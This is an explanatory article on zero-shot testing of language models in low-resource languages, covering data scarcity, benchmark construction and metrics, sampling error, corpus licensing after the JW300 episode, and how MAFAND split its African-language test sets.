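# Zero-shot evaluation of large language models in low-resource languages

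## Zero-shot testing and languages with little text

A large language model is a program that learns to continue text by training on enormous amounts of it, mostly from the web. People then use the model for tasks it wasn't specifically trained on, such as sorting news by topic, answering questions about a passage or translating. Zero-shot evaluation measures how well the model does such a task from instructions alone. Few-shot evaluation adds a handful of solved examples to the instructions.

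The method matters most for low-resource languages, which have little digital text or annotated data, however many people speak them. Annotated (or labelled) data is text to which people have added the answer a system should give. The older way to build a language tool was to train a system on thousands of labelled examples, which nobody has collected for most languages. A model that works from instructions might not need them for training, but testing it still requires a much smaller number.

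### Speakers, text and labels

A language's number of speakers is a poor guide to how much digital text or annotated data it has. *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020) opens by comparing two unnamed national languages, which the conference slides identify as Dutch and Somali. Dutch has 29 million native speakers and 2 million Wikipedia articles, while Somali has 18 million speakers and 5,500 articles. Dutch therefore has 1.6 times the speakers but about 360 times the articles. The catalogues of two large distributors of language datasets, the Linguistic Data Consortium and the European Language Resources Association, list 69 items containing Dutch and 2 containing Somali.

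From the same two measures, Wikipedia pages for unlabelled text and catalogue entries for labelled data, they sorted nearly 2,500 languages into six classes.

| Class | Their name for it | Text and labels | Examples | Languages | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Left-Behinds | virtually none of either | Dahalo, Warlpiri | 2,191 | 1.0 billion |
| 1 | Scraping-Bys | some text, almost no labels | Cherokee, Greenlandic | 222 | 1.0 billion |
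| 2 | Hopefuls | a small set of labelled data | Zulu, Maltese, Irish | 19 | 300 million |
| 3 | Rising Stars | much text, too few labels | Indonesian, Hebrew | 28 | 1.1 billion |
| 4 | Underdogs | much text, fewer labels than class 5 | Russian, Korean | 18 | 1.6 billion |
| 5 | Winners | much of both | English, Japanese | 7 | 2.5 billion |

The measures are crude because they count every dataset as one unit, whatever its size, and ignore datasets outside the two catalogues. Languages in the same class can also differ in most other respects. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (Nigatu et al., 2024) compares two languages from class 0. Warlpiri, in Australia, is stable and has four times as many speakers as Numma-guhooni, in Kenya, which is endangered. Still, Mbengue found no other quantitative scheme when she reviewed work from 2020 to 2025 on how to categorise languages by their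 digital coverage (*In Data or Invisible*, 2026).

Most researchers use the term "low-resource" without any classification scheme. Nigatu and colleagues read 150 papers on "low-resource" languages and found that the most common criterion was a lack of labelled data, at 39.8%, while a lack of digitised text accounted for 1.7%. *Endangered Languages are not Low-Resourced!* (2021) lists languages that researchers had called low-resource, including Chinese, Arabic, Japanese and Finnish. Readers of any general claim about "low-resource languages" therefore need to check which languages the researchers tested.

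The gap has persisted since 2020. Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy*, counted the models available for 6,003 languages on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. Among languages with at least one model, speaker numbers explain only about 30% of the variation in model counts (with both on a logarithmic scale), and a language with ten times as many speakers has about twice as many models on average. Nigerian Pidgin has some 85 million speakers and 10 models. Breton, with about 200,000 speakers, has as many models as Igbo, with about 31 million. The counts show where developers put effort, but a listed model may work badly.

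Text is also unevenly distributed across languages. *FineWeb2* (2025), a collection of web text for training language models, covers 1,868 pairs of language and script, but only 203 have at least 10,000 documents. In 70% of the pairs, over half the documents come from sites related to the Bible or Wikipedia. These figures are uncertain because software identifies the language of each page. When native speakers checked 2,000 documents that the software had labeled as Gilaki, a language of northern Iran, about 2% were in Gilaki. Filtering by word lists raised the share to 27%.

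### From corpus to score

*GlotEval* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2025), a toolkit for testing models in many languages, divides an evaluation into data preparation, inference (running the model), post-processing and computing a metric. To follow one item through these stages, suppose a sentence in Wolof, a language of Senegal, reports a trial of a malaria vaccine, and the evaluation tests whether a model can recognise the sentence's topic.

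The sentence comes from a corpus, a collection of texts gathered for study or for building systems. A widely used one is FLORES-200, for which professional translators put English sentences from web articles into 203 other languages. It is a parallel corpus, meaning that each sentence is paired with its translations. The label, "health", comes from SIB-200, in which annotators assigned each English sentence to one of seven topics and gave every translation the same label. This saves annotating the sentences again in 203 languages, and translation usually preserves the topic. But nobody read the Wolof sentence to choose its label, so if the translation is garbled, the model may be marked wrong because of the translator's error.

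A split is the division of a dataset into parts for training, development and testing. The test part of SIB-200 has 204 sentences per language. A zero-shot test doesn't use the training part, but it can provide a comparison. In *mSTEB*, a suite of speech and text benchmarks (fixed sets of test items, each with a scoring rule), Beyene, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained a smaller model on the English training sentences and tested it in the other languages. Such a model is called a fine-tuned baseline. Overlap between the parts is called leakage and must be avoided. Ideally, the test sentences are also absent from the language model's pretraining text; their presence there is called contamination.

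The researchers then insert the sentence into a prompt template, whose wording is the same for all 204 items. The template in *mSTEB* includes the seven topics, the name of the language and a request for the statement's topic, and it ends with "Return only the category, no other text." The instructions are in English even when the sentence is in Wolof, because earlier work had found that English instructions work well with these models.

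The model's output could be "Health", "This sentence is about health", "Medicine", or the right word in Wolof or French. A script has to match each output to one of the seven labels or count it as wrong. If the script accepts only exact matches, a model that identifies the right topic but answers in a full sentence gets no credit. A looser script that searches the output for any label will read "not politics but health" as "politics" if it looks for politics first. Where researchers can see the model's internal probabilities, they can avoid this problem by computing the probability of each label and choosing the most likely one. This always yields an answer, but it doesn't test whether the model follows the format, so matching outputs and comparing probabilities can give different scores for the same model on the same sentences.

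This setup is zero-shot only in that the model is given no solved Wolof examples, either in training for the task or in the prompt. The researchers still need a test set with correct answers to count how many of the 204 outputs are right.

A development set, a further small batch of labelled items, is useful for choosing the wording of the prompt, which can affect the results. Panahi, Kelleher and Nedumpozhimana, in the *Proceedings of the Second Workshop on Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2026), tested six models on natural language inference in Farsi, where the model decides whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. They used eight versions of the prompt and found that changing the order of premise and hypothesis significantly affected how stable the predictions were. A researcher who tries several wordings on the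 test set and reports the best has picked partly for quality and partly for luck. Choosing the wording on the development set keeps that luck from inflating the test score. Beyene and colleagues had no budget for trying prompts in over 200 languages, so they took the best prompt for each task from AfroBench, which had compared three to five prompts in up to 55 languages, and ran each task once. This avoids tuning on the test set, but the best prompt elsewhere may not be the best for Wolof.

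### Three metrics

*Accuracy* is the share of items the model gets right, and it means little without the score that guessing would earn. The inference test in *mSTEB* has three labels in equal numbers for nearly every language, so a guesser gets 33.3%. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, got 49.1% on average for the languages of the Americas and Oceania and 84.8% for those of western, northern and southern Europe. Chance puts the 49.1% in its place. A common correction is

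rescaled score = 100 × (accuracy − chance) / (100 − chance),

which is 0 for a guesser and 100 for a perfect model. GPT-4o's two figures become 23.7 and 77.2. The correction can reverse an order. In the tests of *FineWeb2*, one small model trained on Turkish web text got 60.7% on a task with two options and 42.4% on a task with four. Rescaled, these are 21.3 and 23.3.

*Macro-F1* deals with unequal labels. Take a sentiment test with 80 positive and 20 negative sentences. A model labels 78 of the positive ones correctly and only 4 of the negative ones, and its accuracy is 82%, which sounds respectable until one notices that answering "positive" every time earns 80%. For each label, F1 combines precision (how many of the model's uses of the label are right) and recall (how many of the items with that label it finds):

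F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

For "positive", precision is 78/94 and recall is 78/80, so F1 is 0.90. For "negative", precision is 4/6 and recall is 4/20, so F1 is 0.31. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the two, 0.60, so the rare label counts as much as the common one. Answering "positive" every time gives a macro-F1 of 0.44.

*chrF* scores translation, where no single answer is right. It measures how many short sequences of characters the model's output shares with a reference translation by a person. Let chrP be the share of the output's sequences that also occur in the reference, and chrR the share of the reference's sequences that also occur in the output, each averaged over sequence lengths from one to six characters. Then

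chrF = 100 × (1 + β²) × chrP × chrR / (β² × chrP + chrR),

usually with β = 2, which gives recall more weight than precision. Suppose the reference is the Swahili word *vitabu* ("books") and the model writes *kitabu* ("book"). The two share 5 of 6 single letters, 4 of 5 pairs, 3 of 4 triples, 2 of 3 sequences of four, 1 of 2 of five, and not the whole word. The average is 0.59 for both chrP and chrR, and chrF is 59. A metric that compares whole words would give 0. This is why researchers prefer character scores for languages that build many forms from one stem, though it is also a warning, since 59 is generous for a translation that gets the number wrong. The variant in *mSTEB*, chrF++, adds matches of single words and word pairs.

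### How far luck moves a score

A test set is a sample of the sentences one might have used, and another sample would have given another score. If a model's true accuracy is p, each item is a draw that comes out right with probability p and has variance p(1 − p). Averaging n independent items divides the variance by n, so the standard error, the typical distance between the measured and the true accuracy, is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a model with 60% correct:

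| Items | Standard error | Rough 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.9 points | 50 to 70% |
| 500 | 2.2 points | 56 to 64% |
| 2,000 | 1.1 points | 58 to 62% |

The Wolof topic test has 204 sentences, which gives a standard error of 3.4 points, so two models scoring 58% and 62% are effectively tied. Halving the standard error takes four times as many items, which is expensive when each one needs a translator.

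The formula can also be used to estimate how much choosing prompts on the test set inflates the score. If five prompts each have a true accuracy of 60%, and their sampling errors on those 204 sentences are independent, the best of the five will score about 64% on average. Because the prompts are tested on the same sentences, their errors are partly shared and the gain is smaller, but it is still spurious. The standard error covers only the sampling of items. Wrong labels, bad translations and an over-strict scoring script push the score in one direction however many items there are.

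### What goes into a Wolof score

Suppose a model scores 60% on the Wolof topic test, and the sample is large enough for the figure to be reliable. It is still unclear what the model is good at, because the score depends on its command of Wolof, its skill at sorting texts by topic, which it learned mostly in English, and its ability to follow the prompt's format. A model with hardly any Wolof may guess well from a place name or a borrowed French word, while one that reads Wolof decently may lose a third of its points by answering in full sentences.

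Cross-lingual transfer is the use in one language of a skill learned mostly in another. In *mSTEB*, the topic classification baseline learned the task only from English examples, yet its average score across the other languages came close to those of the large models. A model could therefore score well on topic classification in Wolof after learning the task entirely from English, with just enough Wolof to connect the two languages.

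Researchers can separate these components to some extent. They can give the model the same sentences in English. If it scores 88% there and 60% in Wolof, topic sorting is not the main difficulty. They can count the outputs that the scoring script failed to read. They can also translate each item into English before the model sees it, a procedure called translate-test, so that the translation system has to understand Wolof and the model does not. Finally, they can vary the language of the instructions, since a model given instructions in Wolof has to understand the request in Wolof as well as the sentence. Luo and colleagues tested two models on translation with prompts in English, Chinese, Finnish and the source language. EMMA-500, built for many languages, beat the older Llama-2-7B on most language pairs, and its lead was larger when the prompts were not in English.

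Zero-shot scores in the same language can vary widely between tasks. Das, in the *Proceedings of the Second Workshop on Language Models for Low-Resource Languages*, tested recent models on Kamtapuri, a language of North Bengal that shares its script and much of its vocabulary with Bengali. The models reached up to 88% accuracy in translation. They scored 0% when they had to write Kamtapuri zero-shot with the word forms that distinguish it from Bengali, compared with more than 96% on a control set in standard Bengali. Five solved examples raised the Kamtapuri score to 10%. Das attributes this to a bias towards Bengali rather than a lack of knowledge. That may be right, but the 88% does not establish it, because a model that knows only Bengali could probably understand a good deal of Kamtapuri.

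## JW300 and the licences of African language corpora

The Wolof topic test exists because its makers were free to translate web articles, label the sentences and publish the result. Text that can be reused this freely is hard to find in most African languages. From 2019 many researchers relied on JW300, a large corpus whose owner had never agreed to the use. When they lost access to it, licences became a practical concern for anyone who builds datasets in these languages.

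### A corpus and its owner

Agić and Vulić (2019) presented *JW300*, a parallel corpus of over 300 languages with about 100,000 sentence pairs per language pair on average. They crawled jw.org, the website of the Jehovah's Witnesses, and took mainly the translated editions of two magazines, *The Watchtower* and *Awake!*. The crawl yielded 1.33 million articles and 109 million sentences, which they aligned across all language pairs. Most of the corpus was magazine prose, though later accounts often describe it as a set of Bible translations.

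On their conference poster, Agić and Vulić described JW300's licence as "CC-BY-NC-SA-ish". CC stands for Creative Commons, a non-profit organisation that writes standard copyright licences, and the other letters stand for conditions explained below. They added "-ish" because the label was their guess at what the website's terms amounted to.

Masakhane, a grassroots network that has grown to more than 2,000 African researchers, built much of its early work on JW300. For many African languages, the corpus was one of the few large sources of the aligned sentences that translation systems learn from, and developers across the continent could use it to train a first model for their own language. According to Teresa Hackett of the library organisation EIFL, Masakhane asked for legal advice as the project grew, turning to the Centre for Intellectual Property and Information Technology Law (CIPIT)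 in Nairobi. CIPIT found that a copyright notice on the website expressly excluded text and data mining, the automated processing of large amounts of text. It then asked the Jehovah's Witnesses for permission on Masakhane's behalf, and they declined. The case study *Masakhane* dates CIPIT's audit to 2023, but speakers were already describing its outcome at a conference in Pretoria that January, so CIPIT probably did the work earlier.

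It is less clear that everyone who used JW300 broke the law. Melissa Omino, then CIPIT's acting director, pointed out that a researcher in the United States might reasonably rely on fair use, while Kenya has a narrower exception and Ghana has no comparable one. European Union law lets research organisations mine text for scientific purposes even if a contract forbids it. Elsewhere, a website's terms of service may bind its users even where copyright law would permit the use. Masakhane's members lived in many countries, so the same download exposed some of them to more legal risk than others, and a shared project can't easily publish for only some of its contributors.

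OPUS, a website hosting parallel corpora from many sources, removed JW300 after the audit, according to *Open but Incompatible* (van Gassen, 2026). Masakhane stopped using the data. Accounts of the models it had already trained differ slightly. Hackett reports that they still existed, while according to the case study, the project could not deploy or share them.

Masakhane then turned to text that communities produce themselves. The usual example is Kencorpus, a collection of 5.6 million words and 177 hours of speech in Swahili, Dholuo and Luhya. Three Kenyan universities had started it in early 2021, so it was less a response to the audit than an existing project that met a need. According to the Lacuna Fund, which supports such datasets, its parallel part has about 12,400 sentences translated between Swahili and either Dholuo or one of three Luhya dialects. That is a small fraction of what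 JW300 offered, which is a serious loss for anyone training a translation system. But a zero-shot test needs only a few hundred sentences, and people who commission the text for a small corpus can decide who may use it.

### What the clauses allow

Making a benchmark from existing text involves dividing it into items and splits, adding labels, sometimes translating it, and publishing the result. Under copyright, translating or republishing a text normally requires the owner's permission. A Creative Commons licence gives this permission in advance, subject to up to four conditions.

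*Attribution* (BY) requires users to credit the source, link to the licence and indicate what they changed. *Share-alike* (SA) requires anyone who publishes an adapted version to use the same licence. *Non-commercial* (NC) prohibits use for commercial advantage. *No derivatives* (ND) prohibits publishing adapted versions. With CC0, owners give up their rights as far as the law allows.

| Licence | Publishing a translated or annotated version | Conditions on that version |
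|---|---|---|
| CC0 | allowed | none |
| CC BY | allowed | credit, with changes indicated |
| CC BY-SA | allowed | credit; same licence |
| CC BY-NC | allowed | credit; no commercial use |
| CC BY-NC-SA | allowed | credit; no commercial use; same licence |
| CC BY-ND | not allowed | only the unaltered text may circulate, with credit |

Attribution requires the maker of a benchmark to keep track of each sentence's source through shuffling and splitting. Share-alike determines the licence of the finished benchmark, so the maker can no longer choose it. The limits of the non-commercial condition are unclear. It clearly allows a university group to report scores, but it may not allow a company to run the same test to decide whether a model it sells is ready for Hausa speakers, and a cautious legal department will probably not approve that use.

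### Van Gassen's audit

Van Gassen traced the licences of more than twenty corpus families used in African language processing. He found that Creative Commons licences dominate these releases, but that researchers rarely apply the rules on which of them can be combined. He drew up a compatibility matrix with six tiers of licence and applied it to the corpora available for three languages, Kituba (with Munukutuba), Zarma and Moore. He also documented four kinds of failure, with one case of each. This sample is too small to estimate a failure rate for African corpora in general, but the four cases differ enough that a single check would not catch them all.

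The problem with JW300 is outright prohibition. WAXAL, a collection of over 14,100 hours of speech in 27 African languages, instead has a licence label that doesn't fit all its parts, since a single label is easy to get wrong when a dataset has several owners. Diack, Nelson and colleagues (2026) explain in *WAXAL* that African universities and companies led the collecting and kept full ownership of the recordings they made. Van Gassen reports that WAXAL's claim to a CC BY 4.0 licence conflicts with the dataset's page on Hugging Face.

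Tanzil, a collection of Quran translations, is labelled CC BY but also carries a no-derivatives restriction. Its OPUS page, which covers 42 languages, also limits the translations to non-commercial use. A benchmark maker who looked only at the label would miss both restrictions. Hosts do not always check licences either. The people who posted a large Bible corpus on Hugging Face write that they lack the resources to verify the licence of each version, some of which have no-derivatives terms, and leave that to the user.

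The last failure comes from dead links, not from permission. Of the 405 source addresses listed for the Congolese Radio Corpus, 402 are dead. This is probably the collection published in 2023 as the Congolese Speech Radio Corpus, with 741 hours of unlabelled audio in Lingala, Tshiluba, Kikongo and Congolese Swahili. If a dataset consists of links, its data are lost when the links die, unless somebody kept copies of the audio. Even then, the evidence of the terms on which the stations published it is lost.

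Datasets can also fall short of their descriptions. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) reports that the public release of TukaBench has 300 Hausa items, although its paper describes 986, and that NaijaOffens, a Hausa dataset of offensive language, was announced but never released. The TukaBench page loads and the citation is correct, so readers can find the shortfall only by opening the files and counting the items.

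### Does a no-derivatives clause forbid annotation?

Van Gassen writes in the abstract of a June 2026 preprint that a no-derivatives clause "silently prohibits tokenisation and annotation". Tokenisation means splitting text into words or smaller units, and a language model's software does this to every input before the model processes it. If the claim were right as stated, nobody could lawfully run a model on a text with such a clause, let alone build a test from it.

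The licence itself is less restrictive than that. Version 4.0 allows people to make adaptations but not to share them. A researcher may therefore tokenise, label and even translate the text in private, run models on it and publish the scores, provided the purpose is non-commercial if the licence also has that condition. The older version 3.0 gives no right to make adaptations beyond technical changes of format, so van Gassen's wording is much closer to correct for a corpus released under it.

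The abstract printed in the *Proceedings of Resources for African Indigenous Languages (RAIL) 2026 @ LREC 2026* (2026) has more careful wording, in which the clause prohibits "redistribution of tokenised or annotated derivatives". This is close to the text of version 4.0, but that version counts a change as an adaptation only if it would need the owner's permission under copyright law, and it's arguable whether inserting spaces between words would. Labels in a separate file that refer to sentences by number leave the text unchanged. Sharing 500 whole sentences as a test split is probably allowed too, since the licence covers sharing part of the material. Translation is an adaptation on any reading, which rules out one of the most common ways of making a multilingual benchmark.

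*CANDOR* (2026), a corpus of impaired speech, is an example of the private route. It trained a Portuguese model on 18,273 utterances, of which 18,239 were synthetic speech modelled on recordings under CC BY-NC-ND 4.0. The synthetic set was built without asking for separate permission to make derivatives, which the paper's own later rule would forbid. The paper concludes that this broke no term of the licence because the set was never shared. Other researchers can read the Portuguese results but can't get the synthetic data behind them. If a benchmark were made this way, outside researchers could not check its scores.

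### Merging two corpora

Van Gassen's other rule is that CC BY-SA and CC BY-NC material can't be combined in one published dataset. Suppose a researcher builds a topic test of 500 Zarma sentences, taking 300 from a CC BY-SA corpus and 200 from a CC BY-NC corpus. If she corrects the spelling, labels each sentence and shuffles them into a single file, the rule means she can't publish that file under either licence.

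Suppose a researcher wants to publish a file that combines 200 sentences whose owner prohibits commercial use with 300 whose owner requires adapted versions to stay under CC BY-SA. Releasing the file under CC BY-SA would allow commercial use of the 200 sentences. CC BY-NC and CC BY-NC-SA would violate the terms of the other 300, because both are different licences that prohibit the commercial use CC BY-SA allows. CC BY would violate both owners' terms. She therefore can't publish the file under any standard licence unless an owner grants an exception.

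She can avoid the problem by releasing two files, one with the 300 sentences and their labels under CC BY-SA and the other with the 200 under CC BY-NC, with a short note explaining which is which. The scoring script contains neither corpus, so it can have its own licence. She can still publish a joint score, because a percentage doesn't reproduce any sentences. If a model gets 198 of the 300 right and 110 of the 200, its accuracy is 66% on the first part, 55% on the second and 61.6% overall.

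The separation has drawbacks. A company that avoids the non-commercial part can compute only the 66%, which is higher than the published 61.6% only because the items differ. The standard error also rises, from 2.2 points on 500 items to 2.7 on 300. The researcher should therefore report scores for each part as well as the combined score. She also has to write each item from a single source, because a question adapted from passages in both corpora would be an adaptation of both and could not be split between the files. AfroBench avoids this problem because it is a suite of separately licensed datasets, each completed before they were combined.

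Mixing sources in a corpus can make it impossible to license them separately. *The ÌròyìnSpeech Text Corpus* (2026) describes 24,905 Yorùbá sentences. According to the project's records, about 11,000 of them came from two earlier datasets with non-commercial terms. Editors had split and shortened the sentences and replaced names with local ones. When the team later searched for the borrowed sentences, they found 65 exact matches and 921 partial ones, about 9% of the number in the records. Because they could no longer separate the borrowed material, they released the whole corpus under CC BY-NC. They could do this because both sources were non-commercial. If one had been share-alike without the non-commercial condition, they could not have applied the strictest terms to everything.

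The SELEXINI (2025) corpora follow better practice, with a table listing separate licences for the words and the annotations. In one corpus, the words are under CC0 and the annotations under CC BY-NC-SA. *Assessing the Reusability of Public Speech Resources for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) examines a Central Kurdish release that puts everything under one CC BY-NC-ND licence because the audiobook writers and narrators had given permission on those terms. The paper recommends licensing the recordings, transcripts, model weights and code separately, and stating where each restriction came from.

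### Releasing less than everything

When a source can't be republished, a benchmark maker can publish web addresses, sentence numbers and the new labels, with a script that fetches the text. Each user then makes their own copy and needs the right to do so. This would not have worked for JW300, because the website's notice did not permit anyone to mine it. Links also stop working over time. With only 3 of 405 links still working, the Congolese list would no longer support any test. Long before that many links had failed, two groups running the same benchmark a year apart would have scored their models on different items.

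Researchers can also use restricted data in their experiments and leave it out of the release. Ogayo, Neubig and Black (2022), in *Building African Voices*, built speech synthesisers for African languages, including Suba, an endangered language of Kenya and Tanzania with fewer than 10,000 native speakers. They aligned 24.8 hours of Suba recordings from Bible.is, but could not redistribute the audio and so left it out of their public CC BY-SA collection. They also recorded about 100 minutes of Suba at a local radio station. Two listeners compared synthesisers built from each source and generally preferred the one built from the new recordings. When it used the full 100 minutes, one listener chose it in 17 of 20 comparisons and the other in all 20. Two listeners are few, and the Bible recordings did better on an automatic measure of sound quality, but the data they could release seems to have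 been good enough on its own. They also published their alignment code, so that someone with lawful access to the Bible audio could repeat the rest of the work.

*Omni-JEV* (2026), which deals with decisions from text and speech, uses a corpus that mixes sources with different and partly undocumented terms. It publishes aggregate results and a record of where the data came from, but no recordings, labels or model weights. This avoids the risk of breaching the sources' terms, but other researchers cannot rerun the experiments.

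### Community licences

A few groups have written new licences in place of the standard ones. The most detailed for an African language is in *The Esethu Framework* (Rajab, Aremu and colleagues, 2025), which applies it to ten hours of isiXhosa speech, recorded by eight speakers reading from a South African government magazine. Researchers get the data under CC BY-NC-SA. Commercial users need a separate agreement and pay a fee, which is waived for African entities. A company counts as African if it is registered and has its headquarters in an African country or, if it operates elsewhere, its largest shareholding is African. The commercial agreement obliges the partners to spend all proceeds on making more data in isiXhosa or, if they agree, in another African language.

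The economics are the weak part. Rajab and colleagues project that the dataset will grow from 10 hours to 893 within twelve months, funded by monthly licence revenue that starts at 1% of the dataset's original cost and grows 20% a quarter. At a constant cost per hour, that revenue would pay for a tenth of an hour of recording in the first month and about 1.6 hours over the year. Their projection must assume much cheaper recording or much higher revenue than these figures imply, and they report no income so far. The reinvestment clause may divide revenue fairly, but there is no evidence yet that the licence will bring in much.

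Another effort is the Nwulite Obodo Open Data License (NOODL), which sets different terms for different kinds of user. *NOODL. An experiment in equitable data licensing* (Tarkowski, 2026) examines it as a response to the power imbalances that open licences ignore. The Institute of African Digital Humanities released nearly six hours of read Kituba speech under it in December 2025. GhanaNLP, an open-source initiative for Ghanaian languages, based the terms for its translation corpora on CC BY-NC-SA and added its own. These include bans on military applications and on removing cultural or dialectal references (*GhanaNLP Parallel Corpora*, 2026). Many benchmark makers standardise dialect words so that a scoring script can match them, and they would have to ask permission first to do this with GhanaNLP's corpora.

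### Open release or community control

The argument for openness begins with the scarcity of data in African languages. In *How African NLP Experts Are Navigating the Challenges of Copyright*, Okorie and Marivate (2024) make many criticisms of the usual form of this argument, but they grant that open sharing helped African research groups to grow, and they report over 500,000 downloads of Kencorpus. Open data also lets outsiders audit the systems built on it. Lawyers in many countries already know the standard licences, unlike custom ones, and Okorie and Omino (2025), though they argue for NOODL, credit standard licences with legal clarity and with working across borders. Each new licence must also be checked for compatibility with the others, and researchers already neglect these checks.

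Okorie and Marivate object that open licensing puts the burden on the people who supply the data. They cite an Igbo saying to the effect that asking people to bring things is easy when the things are in somebody else's bag. In the MakerereNLP project, volunteers in East Africa donated recordings of their voices, and the project licensed the data under CC BY-SA, which allows a company to build a product from the recordings and sell it to the people who made them. CC0 would not even require the company to credit them. Creative Commons has acknowledged that its licences can't prevent extractive reuse once content is open, and that funders often require CC BY or CC0, which leaves communities little to decide. A lack of suitable licences can also keep data from being released at all. Rajab and colleagues mention an earlier project that produced more than 5,000 sentences in Oshindonga, a Namibian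 variety, with English translations, but could not release them because it lacked a licence that would benefit the people who had made them.

A licence restriction may not benefit the speakers of a language. Okorie and Marivate doubt that a non-commercial clause leaves much room to earn money, since data are hard to track once they have gone into a model, and the same doubt applies to Esethu's fees. The speakers also may not control the texts in their language. The publisher that refused Masakhane was an American religious organisation, and its refusal gave Yorùbá and Zulu speakers no say in how the texts were used.

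The licensing trade-offs for test sets differ somewhat from those for training data. A test set is useful to speakers mainly when the companies whose models they use run it, and a non-commercial clause discourages those companies from doing so. But a freely copied test set ends up on the web and then in pretraining text, so a community that grants access on request also protects its benchmark from contamination. A project could lawfully release a few hundred test sentences under CC BY and keep the larger training set under a community licence. It would then have to expect the test sentences to leak into training data eventually, and to commission new ones when they do.

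## MAFAND: test sets cut from undivided corpora

Many corpora in low-resource languages come as one undivided file, so the benchmark maker has to decide which sentences will test the models and which may train them. This choice can change a fine-tuned model's score by several points, and sometimes the models' ranking.

MAFAND, a collection of news translations in 16 African languages, required several such decisions. Adelani, Alabi and colleagues built it with the Masakhane network and described it in *A Few Thousand Translations Go A Long Way!* (2022). Suites such as AfroBench still use it. For eleven languages, they collected English or French articles from local news sites, and professional translators translated 5,000 to 8,000 sentences into each language over one to four months. For the other five, other projects had already built corpora of translated news.

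### Five existing corpora

| Language | Training | Development | Test | How the team drew the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hausa | 3,098 | 1,300 | 1,500 | cut one corpus of 5,898 sentences |
| Igbo | 6,998 | 1,500 | 1,500 | cut one corpus of 9,998 sentences |
| Swahili | 30,782 | 1,791 | 1,835 | trained on an existing corpus, tested on newer articles |
| Yorùbá | 6,644 | 1,544 | 1,558 | kept only the news sentences of a mixed corpus |
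| isiZulu | 3,500 | 1,239 | 998 | kept only sentences translated from English |

The Hausa split gives nearly half the corpus to development and testing. Reserving a tenth for each, as is common, would leave a test set of about 590 sentences. For a model with 60% accuracy, the larger test set lowers the standard error from 2.0 points to 1.3, and it also makes translation scores steadier. The smaller training set seems acceptable. In the three languages where Adelani and colleagues varied the amount of training text, 2,500 news sentences were enough for a fine-tuned multilingual model to beat one trained from scratch on far more text, most of it religious.

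For Hausa and Igbo, the MAFAND paper gives the sizes of the parts but not the rule for assigning sentences to them, so a reader can't tell whether sentences from the same article stayed together. The MAFAND team later noticed another weakness in the Hausa corpus, which came from Iran, where Hausa is not a local language. They added 2,767 newly translated sentences from Global Voices, an international news site, and the Nigerian newspaper *Premium Times* to the training part, which grew to 5,865 sentences. The 1,500 test sentences still come from the Iranian corpus, so a system that gets better at translating Nigerian news may score little higher on the test.

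For Swahili, MAFAND uses an entire existing Global Voices corpus as training data. The development and test sets contain 3,626 sentences from articles the site published between 2019 and 2021, matched with their translations and checked by Swahili speakers. The speakers thus spent their time on the sentences that determine the scores, where an error does more harm than in a training set of 30,000 sentences. This method requires a source that is still publishing.

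The Yorùbá sentences come from MENYO-20k, which Adelani's dissertation, *Natural Language Processing for African Languages* (2022), describes as the first multi-domain parallel corpus of Yorùbá and English. Its 20,000 sentence pairs include TED talks, books, software text, proverbs and news. Keeping only the news leaves 9,746 pairs, about half, and makes the Yorùbá test comparable with the other fifteen. However, the test doesn't measure how well a model translates proverbs or software text.

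The isiZulu corpus, Umsuka, already had an evaluation set, but it mixed sentences translated from English with sentences translated into English. Adelani and colleagues kept only the sentences translated from English, as in the rest of MAFAND, which removed more than half of the 9,703 training sentences.

### Row, document, date and domain

| Cut by | What training and test text still share | What a good score supports |
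|---|---|---|
| row | articles, names, topics, period | handling more sentences from texts the model has partly seen |
| document | outlets, period, running stories | handling new articles of the same kind |
| date | outlets and their style | handling articles about later events |
| domain | the language | handling a different kind of text |

Splitting by row means shuffling the sentences and dividing them among the parts. It's easy and gives each part the same mixture of topics, but it also puts sentences from the same article in both the training and test parts. In one test sentence in Fon, a language of Benin, a surname is spelled Alimanyidokpo. The French reference spells it Alimagnidokpo, and a fine-tuned model wrote Alimanyion. If the training part had contained another sentence from that article, the model could have learned the French spelling there, raising its score without improving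 its Fon.

Splitting by document avoids this by keeping each article whole. In a very small corpus, each text can serve as the test set in turn, as in the story-level cross-validation used for Komi-Yazva. Splitting by date is stricter, because later articles bring new names and events. It also keeps test sentences out of the pretraining data of any model older than the articles, but this no longer works for articles from 2019 to 2021.

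MAFAND also provides a way to measure the effect of splitting training and test data by domain. Most existing parallel text for its languages was religious, from JW300 for eleven of them and the Bible for the other five. Adelani and colleagues trained models on this text alone and tested them on both religious text and news, using BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 based on the word sequences a translation shares with a reference. BLEU was much lower on news in every language. The drop was 59% for Nigerian Pidgin, which is close to English, 67% for isiZulu, which had 667,000 religious sentences to train on, and 95.5% for Ghomálá', a language of Cameroon with only 8,000 Bible verses.

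The errors reflect the religious training text. The model wrote "scroll" in a Luganda sentence about the world's first full novel, and "grasshoppers" in a Bambara sentence about a political transition that rests on three pillars. Models also trained on news wrote "book" and "pillars". Part of the drop may reflect an easy religious test, since its sentences come from the same scriptures and magazines as the training text. Even so, a developer who had tested only on rows held out from the religious corpus would have published a score several times too high for news translation.

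The reverse transfer worked better. Fine-tuning on MAFAND's news raised a model's score on Wikipedia text from 2.8 to 19.9 for English into Igbo, on a variant of BLEU that compares pieces of words. But for Swahili into English, the score fell slightly, from 26.9 to 25.8.

### How much a shuffle leaks

Leakage is worst when the same item appears in a dataset several times, for instance in several translations, paraphrases or model outputs. Suppose each item appears V times, and a shuffle by row sends a share r of the rows to training. Take one test row. It has V − 1 siblings, and each of them misses the training part with probability 1 − r. All of them miss it with probability (1 − r)^(V−1). The expected share of test rows with at least one sibling in training is therefore

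1 − (1 − r)^(V−1).

When rows are shuffled and 80% go to training, a test row has an 80% chance of sharing its item with a training row if the item appears twice, 96% if it appears three times and 99.84% if it appears five times. The chance is zero if each item has only one row. Umsuka supplies two isiZulu translations for each English sentence, and Adelani and colleagues used only the first. If they had kept both and split the shuffled rows this way, about 80% of test rows would have had their English sentence in training.

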